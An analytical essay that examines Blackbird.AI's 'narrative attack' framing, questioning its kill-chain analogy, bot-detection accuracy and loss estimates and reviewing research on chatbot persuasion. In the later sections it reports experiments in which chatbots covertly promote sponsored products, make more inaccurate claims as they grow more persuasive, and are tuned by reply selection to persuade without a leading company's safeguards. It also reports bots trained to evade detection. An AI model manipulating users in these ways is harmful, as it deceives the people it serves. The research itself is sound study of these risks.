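# Blackbird.AI's "narrative attack" argument and the debate over AI misuse

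## What is a "narrative attack", and how far does it resemble a cyberattack?

The US company Blackbird.AI uses the term "narrative attack" for a story that spreads online through deceptive tactics and harms the person, company or government it concerns. Blackbird.AI sells software and analysis for tracking such stories, which it calls narrative intelligence. It argues that generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio and video on request) has made these attacks cheap and fast, and that companies should guard against them much as they guard against hackers. The comparison with hacking affects which department takes charge of the problem and what evidence that department wants before it acts.

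### The company and its terms

Wasim Khaled, now chief executive, and Naushad UzZaman founded Blackbird.AI in 2017. Khaled said in Fortune's *How one company is unmasking the bad actors who use AI* (2024) that they had wanted to build a consumer product but lacked the capital, so they turned to brands and governments, which could pay. The company's main product, Constellation, gathers posts from social media, news sites and the dark web, groups them into narratives and scores each one for risk. In January 2026 the company announced $28 million in new funding, which brought its total to $58 million. Several of its backers come from the cybersecurity industry. The press release, *Blackbird.AI's YoY Momentum Accelerates With 118% ARR Growth* (2026), lists the investment firms Ten Eleven Ventures and Dorilton Ventures and two former chief executives of the antivirus company McAfee, Dave DeWalt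 and Chris Young.

Blackbird.AI's *Glossary of Terms* defines a narrative as "any assertion that shapes perception about a person, place or thing", which covers nearly everything anyone posts about a company. An attack occurs when misinformation and disinformation tactics make a narrative grow and turn harmful. Misinformation is false or outdated information that people share without meaning harm, while disinformation is false information that someone shares to deceive. The glossary also defines malinformation as true information that someone shares to do damage, such as hacked documents.

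Khaled's spoken definition is looser. In a webinar that the company wrote up as *AI-Powered Narrative Attacks are a Cyber Threat Vector*, he described a narrative attack as "the deliberate shaping of perception in a way that can cause significant harm", and added, "It's not about whether something is true or false." In his view, the important factors are how fast the story moves, how coordinated it is and what it influences. The same write-up advises boards to treat narrative attacks as a "business risk equivalent to ransomware or data breaches". Ransomware is malicious software that locks a company's files until the company pays.

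Communications departments have traditionally handled hostile publicity, but Blackbird.AI mainly addresses the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for a company's cybersecurity. In the webinar summary *Narrative Kill Chain*, Khaled argues that the people who break into networks and the people who run hostile campaigns are often the same ("Sometimes they are sitting in the same room"), and that communications teams lack the resources to counter state programs. Dan Lowden, the company's marketing chief, adds in *Narrative Attacks* that security teams are already used to watching for threats. Blackbird.AI also has a commercial interest in this audience. It tells CISOs that the product will raise their standing with the board, and its funding announcement quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending to combat misinformation and disinformation will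 take 10% of marketing and cybersecurity budgets by 2028.

### A rumor of a breach, and a breach

Lowden's list includes the "fake breach", a false report that hackers have robbed a company. An example would be such a report about Tarn Payroll, an invented firm that pays the wages of 400,000 people.

In the seeding stage, an anonymous user of a hacking forum offers to sell Tarn's customer database and attaches a screenshot of fifty made-up names and bank details. The user never accesses Tarn's network, whereas a real breach would start with an intrusion, such as somebody logging in with a stolen password, which would leave an entry in Tarn's records.

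Within an hour, sixty accounts on X and Telegram repost the screenshot with nearly identical captions. At the same point in a real breach, the intruder would be moving from the first machine to others and copying files.

By noon the story has reached a Facebook group for nurses, many of whom Tarn pays. The woman who runs the group believes it and asks whether anyone's wages are safe. Khaled calls such crossing points "bridge nodes". According to *Narrative Attacks Are The Emerging Threat Vector*, a company account of one of his talks, they mark where artificial spread becomes organic and are the most critical moment to intervene. In a breach, an employee may let an intruder in by mistake, but there is no equivalent to crowds of customers lawfully spreading the attack in good faith.

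Meanwhile, Constellation groups the posts into one narrative and scores it for toxicity, manipulation, bot-like activity and anomalous behavior. An analyst sees the high scores and warns Tarn's CISO. Like these scores, an intrusion alarm is only a guess at first, but investigators can check it against logs and files, and can often determine whether data left the network.

Tarn responds by telling customers that it has found no intrusion and that the fifty records match nobody on its books. It also reports the sixty accounts to the platforms. After a real breach, its engineers would shut the intruder out by cancelling the stolen password and repairing the flaw. Tarn has no similar way to remove the nurses' group, and some of the group's members will go on believing the story.

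The CISO does belong in this example, because only the security team can say with authority that no breach took place. But the case is easy, since the claim is false and Tarn has the evidence to disprove it.

### The case for the comparison

The best support for Khaled's "same room" remark comes from outside the company. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (2023), by Ben Nimmo and Eric Hutchins, investigators at Facebook's owner Meta, describes several operations that combined hacking with online disinformation, including Ghostwriter and an unrelated one from Azerbaijan. In 2016 Russian military intelligence hacked, posted on social media, placed articles by invented authors in mainstream outlets and leaked stolen material through a third party, a pattern security analysts call hack-and-leak. A defender who looked only at the intrusion, or only at the posts, would have missed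 part of the operation.

Companies divide the work in roughly this way. Chris Konrad of the technology firm WWT, who joined Khaled in the webinar, said that communications teams cannot see coordinated manipulation early and that the people who protect executives are not thinking about deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people or events. At Tarn, the press office would see the posts but not the logs, which only the security team would have, and that team would have no reason to read a nurses' group. Lowden quotes a large financial institution that was setting up a "fusion center" to bring such departments together. The center is a sensible response to a real gap, whether or not "attack" is the right word.

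The comparison also rests on the idea that hostile campaigns, like intrusions, proceed in stages that a defender can map. In computer security, a list of these stages is called a kill chain. The classic version, which analysts at the defense company Lockheed Martin published in 2011, has seven phases, from reconnaissance to the intruder's final objective. The model appeals to defenders because an intruder must complete every phase, so blocking any one of them stops the attack.

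Others had applied the kill chain to influence operations (coordinated, usually covert efforts to change what an audience believes or does) before Blackbird.AI drew up its seven-stage version in 2021. Schneier (2019), in *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain*, listed eight steps, from finding "the cracks in the fabric of society" to playing the long game. He credited the concept to Anthony Soules, a former US National Security Agency employee, who had based it on a 1980s Soviet campaign that blamed the United States for HIV. Clint Watts proposed a chain for social media companies in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Advanced Persistent Manipulators, Part Three*, and Bergh (2020), at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, adapted the cyber version in *Understanding Influence Operations in Social Media*. Khaled's indifference to truth and falsity also has a precedent in *Adversarial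 Narratives*, a paper for the Global Disinformation Index in which Decker (2019) wrote of "threat actors" and narrative "payloads" and argued that fact-checking does little against campaigns that start from something true.

Schneier saw straight away that "the parallel isn't perfect." Steps in an information operation overlap and can come in any order, he wrote, so disrupting one of them does not stop the whole. If X and Telegram had deleted all sixty accounts at noon, for example, the nurses would still have been worried. Khaled concedes much the same when he says that narrative attacks run on many platforms at once and not in sequence. His company has since replaced its chain with a catalog of tactics, techniques and procedures. The catalog is useful for comparing campaigns and sharing notes, but it does not imply, as the chain did, that breaking one link will end the attack.

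Nimmo and Hutchins's ten-link chain is narrower than Blackbird.AI's framework. They limited it to behavior that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, left out an operation's strategic goals, and wrote that it was not designed for "organic social movements". Their definition of harm covers physical danger, deception and fraud, exposure of personal information, the silencing of people, and the promotion of crime, but not lost sales or a damaged reputation.

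### Can accurate criticism be an attack?

A breach is unauthorized access to a computer system, which is a crime in most countries. Investigators can confirm it and engineers can close it. A narrative is usually lawful speech, which doesn't require permission from the company it is about.

Blackbird.AI's lists include a lot of speech of that kind. Lowden's examples of harmful narratives include strikes, threats of boycotts, calls for class action lawsuits, labor unions, and accusations of greenwashing or racism. The same lists include severe weather and are partly just topics to watch, so it would be unfair to conclude that the company considers every strike an attack. Its catalog of tactics is harder to excuse, because it classifies calls for boycotts and legal action as "adversary behaviors" and puts them under "mobilization" next to calls for violence.

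Suppose a consumer group tests a brand of baby food, finds lead in it, publishes the results accurately and asks its 200,000 members to stop buying it. This is not an attack under the glossary's definition, because nobody has used the tactics of misinformation or disinformation. It does seem to be one under Khaled's definition, since the group acts deliberately, moves fast, coordinates its members and seriously harms the manufacturer. Khaled has applied the term to a fairly similar case. He told Fortune that the backlash against the brewer AB InBev over its campaign with a transgender influencer was a "textbook narrative attack that started not with disinformation" but with something the company had actually done. He added that such episodes are fabricated virality and do not just happen.

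The company would probably reply that it scores conduct, not opinions. Khaled says the platform exists "to detect manipulation and distinguish organic conversations from manufactured ones". If so, the baby-food boycott would get a low manipulation score, and the manufacturer would benefit from learning that its critics are real people with a real complaint. This is a good reply if coordination is a sign of manipulation and the software can recognize manipulation, but neither assumption is secure.

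Coordination is an ordinary part of how people organize, and it can be deceptive without being harmful, or harmful without being deceptive. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) reviewed 125 papers in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* and concluded that authenticity and harmfulness are separate dimensions. Hate groups can be open about who they are, for example, while protesters in the Arab Spring hid their identities from the police and meant no harm. The survey also notes that a company boycott can look harmful to the target and justified to its supporters. Platforms disagree about cases as well. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok reserved large numbers of tickets to a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they never meant to attend, and Facebook's head of security said he would not have acted against them because they had used no fake accounts. Software can find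 groups that act together, but *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have had "only limited results" in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination, or harmless from harmful.

### How reliable is bot detection?

Mannocci and colleagues note that researchers judging whether a coordinated group is genuine commonly fall back on bot scores, which estimate how likely it is that software runs an account. Blackbird.AI also uses bot-like activity as a signal, alongside network analysis and checks for known hoaxes. Its glossary defines bot-like activity as activity "not coming from a human, programmed to do harm", but a detector can only infer this from patterns of posting. Tarn doesn't need that inference, because it can show from its own logs that the rumor is false, whoever spreads it. If the story were true, only the finding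 of manipulation would distinguish an attack from criticism.

Much of the independent evidence concerns Botometer, which scored Twitter accounts from 0 to 1 and was for years the standard academic tool. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) ran it daily for three months on 4,134 accounts already labeled as human or automated, then weighted the results to represent a population in which 15% of accounts were bots. At a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study had used, 41% of the accounts Botometer flagged were human, and it missed about 80% of the bots.

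Among 100,000 accounts, 15,000 of them bots, the tool catches about 3,000 bots and also flags about 2,100 people. Those people are only 2.5% of the 85,000 humans, but humans so outnumber bots that they make up two-fifths of the flagged accounts. If bots were 5% of the population and the error rates stayed the same, roughly seven in ten flagged accounts would belong to people.

In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that Botometer had flagged and found no social bots (automated accounts that pose as people to sway opinion). In April 2018, the tool had classed 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later, the figure was 0.4%. Gallwitz and Kreil suggest it may have fallen because the politicians' accounts had been added to the training data in the meantime.

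Botometer is old, and newer detectors score much higher. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), built to catch bots that run on large language models, reaches about 98% accuracy on two benchmark datasets. Such scores should be read with caution. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), Hays, Schutzman and colleagues scored 98% on one popular dataset with a single yes-or-no question. They traced the high scores on such datasets to how researchers had collected and labeled the accounts, and found that detectors trained on one dataset did badly on others. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that benchmarks inflate detectors' scores by drawing their human accounts at random. It recommends testing detectors on genuine users who post as often as bots do, and a boycott includes many such users.

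The hardest recent test comes from La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*. They used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network, where 80 bots that had learned by trial and error to avoid detection mixed with 225 recruited participants, 86 of them active. The researchers applied three kinds of detector, in ten versions, without first training them on this campaign. Depending on the version, 35% to 56% of the flagged accounts were bots, and overall accuracy was 39% to 56%, about the same as random guessing. One version flagged every account as a bot. The detectors mostly disagreed about which accounts were bots. The participants' pooled reports did better, with 67% of flagged accounts correctly identified, though they missed nearly half of the bots. Retraining the detectors on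 data from the campaign improved them considerably, but a company does not have that data at the start of a new campaign, when an early warning would be most useful.

None of these studies tested Constellation, which may do better. Neither *Narrative Attacks* nor *Narrative Kill Chain* gives an error rate for its scores, so a company that buys a report cannot tell from them how many of the accounts labeled as bots belong to its own customers.

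People are also quick to believe this kind of finding. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that human labelers tend to label accounts they disagree with as bots. In October 2026, after Ukrainian drones struck data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex, viral posts claimed that Russian-run accounts around the German party AfD and other Western movements had fallen silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found that the chart most of the posts relied on showed a real collapse in automated traffic, but that this traffic came mainly from Yandex's search crawler, the program that indexes web pages. It also found that posting in the AfD communities had fallen by only 4% from the previous Sunday, when swings of up to 38% were normal.

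## How much damage do false stories do to companies?

"Each year, private organizations lose $78 billion to narrative attacks," Blackbird.AI writes in *Blackbird.AI for Executive Teams*. *2025's Biggest Narrative Attack Stories*, the company's review of its own output, attributes about $39 billion a year to stock market losses at listed companies. Both numbers come from a 2019 report on "fake news," published three years before ChatGPT, and much of the total has nothing to do with attacks on companies.

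### Where the $78 billion comes from

The source is CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Bad Actors on the Internet* (2019). CHEQ, a cybersecurity company, commissioned it from Roberto Cavazos, a professor at the University of Baltimore. He reached the total by adding up seven items.

| Item | Amount | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market losses | $39 billion | 0.05% of the value of the world's stock markets |
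| Financial misinformation | $17 billion | Losses of US retirement savers through misleading advice |
| Reputation management | $9.54 billion | Forecast size of the market for social media management and analytics in 2022 |
| Public health | $9 billion | Yearly US cost of vaccine-preventable diseases in adults |
| Platform safety | $3 billion | Apparently Facebook's safety spending, going by a remark of Mark Zuckerberg's |
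| Political spending | $0.4 billion | 2% of campaign spending in nine countries |
| Brand safety | $0.25 billion | Roughly the advertising income of extremist and disinformation websites |

The items actually add up to about $79.2 billion. Nearly $30 billion of that involves no targeted company. The retirement item, for instance, is what savers lose when their financial advisers mislead them, and the health item is the whole cost of the diseases, including cases that no false story caused. Brand safety involves companies, but as advertisers whose money goes to bad websites.

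Reputation management is more relevant, since companies do pay to answer false stories. But the $9.54 billion is a forecast of revenue for an entire industry, and reputation management is only one segment. The total also includes other spending, such as what a bakery pays for software to schedule its posts.

To calculate the remaining part, stock market losses, Cavazos estimated that "up to 0.05%" of the market's value was at risk, multiplied this by a world total of $78 trillion and treated the result as an annual loss. He told Institutional Investor that he had used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs, and that the result was "the lower bound". But "up to 0.05%" describes a maximum, which seems inconsistent with a lower bound.

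His largest single case was a journalist's mistake, not an attack on a company. In December 2017, ABC News wrongly reported that Michael Flynn, Donald Trump's former national security adviser, would testify that Trump had told him to contact Russian officials during the 2016 election campaign. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, dropped 38 points in 28 minutes, which CHEQ's report converts into a loss of $341 billion. By the time ABC retracted the story, the loss had shrunk to $51 billion. The initial dip was almost nine times the report's figure for a whole year, which is a good reason not to treat short-lived falls in share prices as money lost.

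Some other examples fit Blackbird.AI's argument much better. A fake press release in 2016 lowered the share price of the French construction company Vinci by more than 18%, and inaccurate rumors on social media in 2019 lowered the share price of the UK's Metro Bank by 11%. But the same list includes a fake takeover story that raised Twitter's share price by 8%.

More recent totals have similar problems. The consultancy Sopra Steria estimates the global economic impact of disinformation in 2024 at $417 billion, but $227 billion of this is consumer spending influenced by fake online reviews. Not all of that spending is a loss, since someone who buys a mediocre product because of a fake review still gets something for the money.

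### The $500 billion forecast

Blackbird.AI's 2026 material gives a larger figure, $500 billion, but describes it in two different ways. In *The RAV3N Report* (2026), its annual survey of the field, the company writes that Gartner expects enterprise spending on the problem to "soon surpass $500 billion", with 10% of marketing and cybersecurity budgets going to it. In *Webinar* (2026), its account of a talk by Khaled, the company presents $500 billion as Gartner's estimate of what disinformation will cost the global economy each year.

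Gartner's current forecast is far lower. In October 2025, the company predicted that enterprise spending on fighting misinformation and disinformation would pass $30 billion by 2028 and take 10% of those budgets (Gartner, 2025).

Blackbird.AI did not make up the $500 billion figure, however. In a March 2024 list of cybersecurity predictions, Gartner (2024) forecast spending of more than $500 billion and a 50% share of budgets, and a copy on an insurance news site preserves that wording. The version now on Gartner's website gives $30 billion and 10% in the prediction itself but still has $500 billion in the introduction. An October 2023 release from Gartner (2023), as it now stands online, also gives the lower figures. Most likely, Gartner made an error in March 2024 and corrected it in the prediction but not the introduction.

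*The RAV3N Report* combines the old total with the new share. If $500 billion were 10% of marketing and cybersecurity budgets, those budgets would total $5 trillion, but Gartner's present numbers imply about $300 billion. Blackbird.AI evidently has the right figure, because BriefGlance's *The Invisible War* (2026), which summarizes the company's press release for the same report, gives $30 billion.

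Gartner forecast spending, not losses, and companies can spend heavily on a small risk or too little on a large one. Some of the forecast spending would also be income for Blackbird.AI.

### Surveys of executives and experts

A survey in *The RAV3N Report*, which Blackbird.AI published in February 2026, found that 58% of organizations had experienced narrative attacks and that 18% felt confident they could detect them. The survey had 183 respondents, according to BriefGlance.

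A random sample of that size would make the 58% accurate to within about seven percentage points, but there is little sign that the sample was random. The company's summary describes the respondents as security and business leaders, from small firms to those with 10,000 or more employees, and lists their sectors. It doesn't explain how the company found them or how many people declined. Nearly all of them were already familiar with narrative attacks, which suggests they were interested in the subject. The definition is also broad, so an executive whose company had recently faced a boycott could honestly answer yes, but that answer would not show how much money the company lost.

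Gartner also sells advice on this subject, but its own survey results are less alarming. In December 2024, Gartner asked 200 senior business and technology executives about misinformation, disinformation and malinformation. Of these executives, 72% said the issues were very or relatively important to their executive committees, but only 30% called them a top-five concern.

Blackbird.AI also cites the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. The company's review of 2025 says the Forum calls "the global narrative attack crisis" humanity's number one short-term threat. The Forum's category is actually "misinformation and disinformation", and its rank depends on the period. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks it fifth for 2026, second over two years and fourth over ten. *Webinar* gives the two-year rank, second, as the rank "for 2026".

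Respondents did rank misinformation above cyber insecurity, which came ninth for 2026 and sixth over two years. That gives some support for taking the two equally seriously, but the rankings reflect opinions. The World Economic Forum surveyed academics, officials, business leaders and others in August and September 2025 and used 1,302 responses. For 2026, each respondent picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis, and 7% picked misinformation. For the longer periods, respondents scored the severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the scores. "Severity" meant harm on a global scale to populations, the economy or environmental resources, so someone worried about elections or vaccines could give misinformation a 7 without thinking about companies.

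### What fake news does to share prices

Financial markets offer better evidence because researchers can compare what happens after false and genuine articles. The working paper *Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019) began with 171 articles that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, had identified as false and paid for. Twenty writers had produced them about 47 companies, for websites where investors share analysis.

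In the three days after a fake article was published, abnormal trading volume rose by over 50% more than after genuine articles, and company-specific share price volatility rose by roughly 40% more. The effects were concentrated among small companies with many individual investors. Most of the fake articles were flattering. Among the smallest tenth of companies by New York Stock Exchange standards, the average fake article pushed the share price up by 8% over six months, but within a year the price was 2.5% below where it had started.

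Kogan and colleagues then used software to check about 350,000 articles from two such websites, Seeking Alpha and Motley Fool, for linguistic signs of deception. The software labeled 2.8% of them fake but could not confidently classify most of the articles as fake or genuine. The researchers found a similar but much weaker pattern, and no effect on the share prices of large companies.

These results are awkward for Blackbird.AI's argument. The companies in the SEC's cases were often behind the fake articles, or at least stood to gain from them. Small firms had paid for the promotion, and Kogan and colleagues found signs that insiders had positioned themselves to profit. The victims were the investors who bought at the inflated price. Blackbird.AI sells mainly to large organizations, and large companies' share prices did not move. Still, a puff piece on an investment site differs from a hostile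 rumor that millions of people see, so the result doesn't prove that large companies are safe from rumors.

The study also found that once the SEC's investigation became public, the trading that followed articles on these sites, including genuine ones, fell by 5.2%. Investors had become more suspicious, and readers' comments mentioned "fake" and "fraud" more often, but those comments did not help predict which articles were fake.

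Hostile articles can do serious damage to a smaller company. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets* describes a study by Austin Moss and Betty Liu, which the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* published in December 2024. They analyzed 125,475 articles from investment sites and found that fake ones tend to be about companies that have complicated accounts and give little guidance about future earnings. Fake articles appear most often in the days before quarterly results, when attention and uncertainty are high, and lose their effect once the results come out.

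Their example is Farmland Partners, a US real estate company. In 2018 a report falsely claimed that the company had fabricated 310% of its previous year's earnings, and the shares fell by more than 40% in a day. The people behind the report had taken short positions, which are bets that a share price will fall. This is the clearest case here of what Blackbird.AI warns about, because somebody deliberately told a damaging lie about a company and investors believed it. But it took only one report and did not involve generative AI. Software that looks for coordinated posting might have found very little before the price fell. Moss recommends that companies protect themselves by publishing clearer accounts, so that investors can check claims against them.

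### The bank rumors and the Bud Light boycott

Blackbird.AI's own case studies are weaker evidence than the Farmland Partners case. In early April 2025, as new US tariffs sent stock markets down, the hashtag #TheBanksAreOutOfMoney spread on X. *How a Coordinated Narrative Attack Shook U.S. Banking Trust* (Patterson, 2025), the company's account of the episode, describes a handful of pseudonymous users who seeded the hashtag and others who shared screenshots of banking-app error messages and urged people to withdraw their money.

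The claim was false, but many of the people repeating it were joking. Know Your Meme's *#TheBanksAreOutOfMoney*, an entry in a user-written encyclopedia of internet jokes, traces the hashtag to a pun about daylight saving time in March 2023. In one popular post from April 2025, the writer reassured readers that "a good sixty or seventy percent" of his money was still in his account. *Should you rush to withdraw all your money from the bank*, on the website The Mary Sue, responded to the rumor by explaining deposit insurance, but also told readers that the posts "aren't fully serious". A few people may well have believed them.

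Patterson acknowledges the satire but argues that somebody engineered the campaign. His evidence is that the accounts were pseudonymous, posted repetitive memes and used overlapping hashtags, all of which is normal when people join in a joke. He also reports that 17.2% of the accounts showed bot-like behavior, which he calls moderate, but the figure is hard to interpret without an error rate. He describes no AI-generated content. He writes that "no systemic financial crisis occurred" and gives no figure for withdrawals. Any fall in bank shares that week would be hard to separate from the effect of the tariffs.

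By the end of the year, *2025's Biggest Narrative Attack Stories* had added to the story "doctored Bloomberg-style dashboard screenshots", which are not in Patterson's account, and had presented the episode as proof that "manufactured crises can have real economic consequences".

Banks have reason to worry about what people say about them, because a bank can fail if enough customers withdraw their money at once. Cookson and Schiller (2023) write in *The economists who studied the tweets that predated the SVB bank run* that a surge of Twitter conversation among investors contributed to the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. But the bank had real losses, so its depositors were not reacting to an invented story. A rumor could bring down a sound bank, but that did not happen in April 2025.

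Khaled discussed the backlash against Bud Light, an AB InBev beer, with Fortune. He acknowledged that the central story was true, and consumers openly called for a boycott. In *Webinar*, he uses the example in a passage about AI-driven campaigns but doesn't name anything AI contributed.

According to the same write-up, "$20 billion in market value disappeared in months". It gives no source or dates for this figure, and the size of a fall in market value depends on which days one compares. Other causes may also have contributed to any fall. Even if the boycott did cost shareholders $20 billion, it happened because drinkers disliked a real advertising campaign. An early warning might have been valuable to the brewer, but the loss doesn't belong in a total for false stories.

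### How the totals compare with cybercrime

The FBI counted 1,008,597 complaints of online crime from victims in the United States in 2025, with nearly $21 billion in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Investment fraud accounted for the largest share, $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier and persuades an employee to send money, accounted for $3 billion, and data breaches for $435 million. None of the ten costliest categories covers public rumor.

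Cavazos's $78 billion and the FBI's total measure different things, so the larger figure doesn't prove that narrative attacks are worse than cybercrime. The FBI adds up what individual victims in one country say they lost. Cavazos's total comes mostly from a model of world stock markets and other people's estimates of medical costs, bad advice and software sales. A company that wires money to a thief loses that money, but a share price can recover the same day, and one investor's loss on a false story may be a short seller's profit.

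The FBI's total is also far too low, since many victims never report a crime. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that the true US cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 was $148.2 billion, over seven times the reported amount. The $78 billion is nearly four times the FBI's total but about half the Federation's estimate. A fair comparison would need a record of the loss from each false story about a company, which Blackbird.AI's published totals don't provide.

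Blackbird.AI often discusses deepfake fraud together with public rumor, which further complicates estimates of the damage from false stories. In its 2026 survey, 35% of respondents named "executive targeting and deepfakes" as a top concern, an answer that combines quite different dangers. PPC Land reports that 22,364 of the complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million, or about 4% of the total. AI-assisted fraud is theft by deception and, unlike public rumor, usually happens in private. CHEQ's report describes an early case in which criminals imitated the voice of an energy company's chief executive and got $243,000 sent to a supplier in Hungary.

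Suppose someone clones the voice of the chief executive of Tarn, the invented payroll company, and phones a clerk to demand an urgent transfer. Software that tracks public narratives won't detect the call because nobody posts about it. The clerk can stop the fraud by hanging up and calling the chief executive back on a known number. *The RAV3N Report* itself recommends such callbacks, along with code words and approval of payments by more than one person.

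## Does generative AI make influence campaigns more effective?

Blackbird.AI argues that generative AI makes influence campaigns cheaper, makes their messages more persuasive, and lets them run with little human work. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Researchers have tested persuasion in large experiments, but most of the evidence on cost and labor comes from investigations of real campaigns.

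### How persuasive are chatbots?

The largest experiments appeared in *Science* in December 2025. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that tried to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The persuasion effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

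Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, while a 200-word message from the same model moved it by 6.1. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Effects on candidate choice may be smaller. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarizes an experiment published in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her.

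A model's size mattered less than its training. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of training were 3.5 points apart. Personal information about the user added less than half a point, surprisingly little given how much people worry about targeted propaganda. Instructions made more difference. A model told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told simply to be persuasive.

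The researchers had a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. According to the study's preprint, this raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Even an operator with a small budget can therefore get a persuasive chatbot without using a leading company's model or facing its safeguards.

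Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but they were also less accurate. When the researchers told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

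However, the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This may not apply to a rumor about a company, because someone has to lie to convince people of a fake data breach but can argue either side of a tax policy with true facts.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with human advocates in campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. Four chatbots raised the share of people expressing any support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9 points, but the researchers adapted the 5.9 from an earlier study because a technical fault had blanked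 out the video in their own.

The comparison between the person and the machine was unequal. The median conversation had seven turns and included 614 words from the chatbot. A video of under a minute can't contain that much or answer a viewer's doubts. A skilled human canvasser might do as well given the same time, but few campaigns could afford one for every voter. Chen and colleagues also found no general benefit from telling models to use facts, and the instruction made GPT-4.1 much less persuasive.

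Those models date from 2025, and it is hard to tell whether newer ones persuade better. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine automated persuasion tests run on the same 15 models. The rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25, where 1 would mean an identical order. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. The rankings differ partly because some models refuse manipulative tasks that others accept.

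### From opinions to actions

People's actions can hurt a company more than their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

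The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed people's opinions and how many petition signatures it won, and different versions did best on each measure. The chatbot mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. If the same is true of boycotts, a chatbot would be most useful for getting a company's existing critics to act. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers do not know whether the effect extends to more demanding decisions.

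*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment on product choices in which 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book from a catalog. A fifth of the titles, chosen at random, were secretly sponsored. Of the readers who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% picked one. The share was slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that only showed sponsored titles first, and rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to promote them.

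A "Sponsored" label and an advance warning lowered that share only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but participants correctly identified promoted books less than 10% of the time on average. The stakes were low, since most participants in every group would have preferred a dollar to the book they picked.

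### Why a social media post is different

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most had agreed to spend several minutes with a chatbot. Even the 6.1 points for GPT-4o's written message came from participants whose task was to read 200 words. Someone scrolling past a post about a bank may look at it for a second or two, has no reason to trust the account that posted it, and can't question it. Another user may also have replied that the post is nonsense.

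If one in twenty people who came across such a message while scrolling read it as carefully as those participants did, and the rest ignored it, the average effect across the whole group would be about 0.3 points. The true fraction could be higher or lower, but experiments that guarantee attention cannot measure it.

Both research teams led by Hackenburg recognize this problem. The *Science* experiments found that long conversations full of information work best, but Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people will put up with them outside a survey. The petition researchers suggest that a persuader's main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all, rather than finding the right technique.

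People start conversations with chatbots about what to buy, among other things, so the book experiment is closer to ordinary life than a political debate with a stranger's chatbot. But in that setting, whoever controls the chatbot has the influence, and an anonymous user who posts a rumor about Tarn, the invented payroll company, does not control it. Software that monitors public posts would also miss a biased shopping assistant, because its conversations are private.

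### What real campaigns use AI for

Ben Nimmo, who helped write Meta's kill chain and now investigates influence operations at OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI helps operators produce more material and translate it better. According to the public broadcaster KQED, he added that AI doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting the material in front of people in a way that seems credible.

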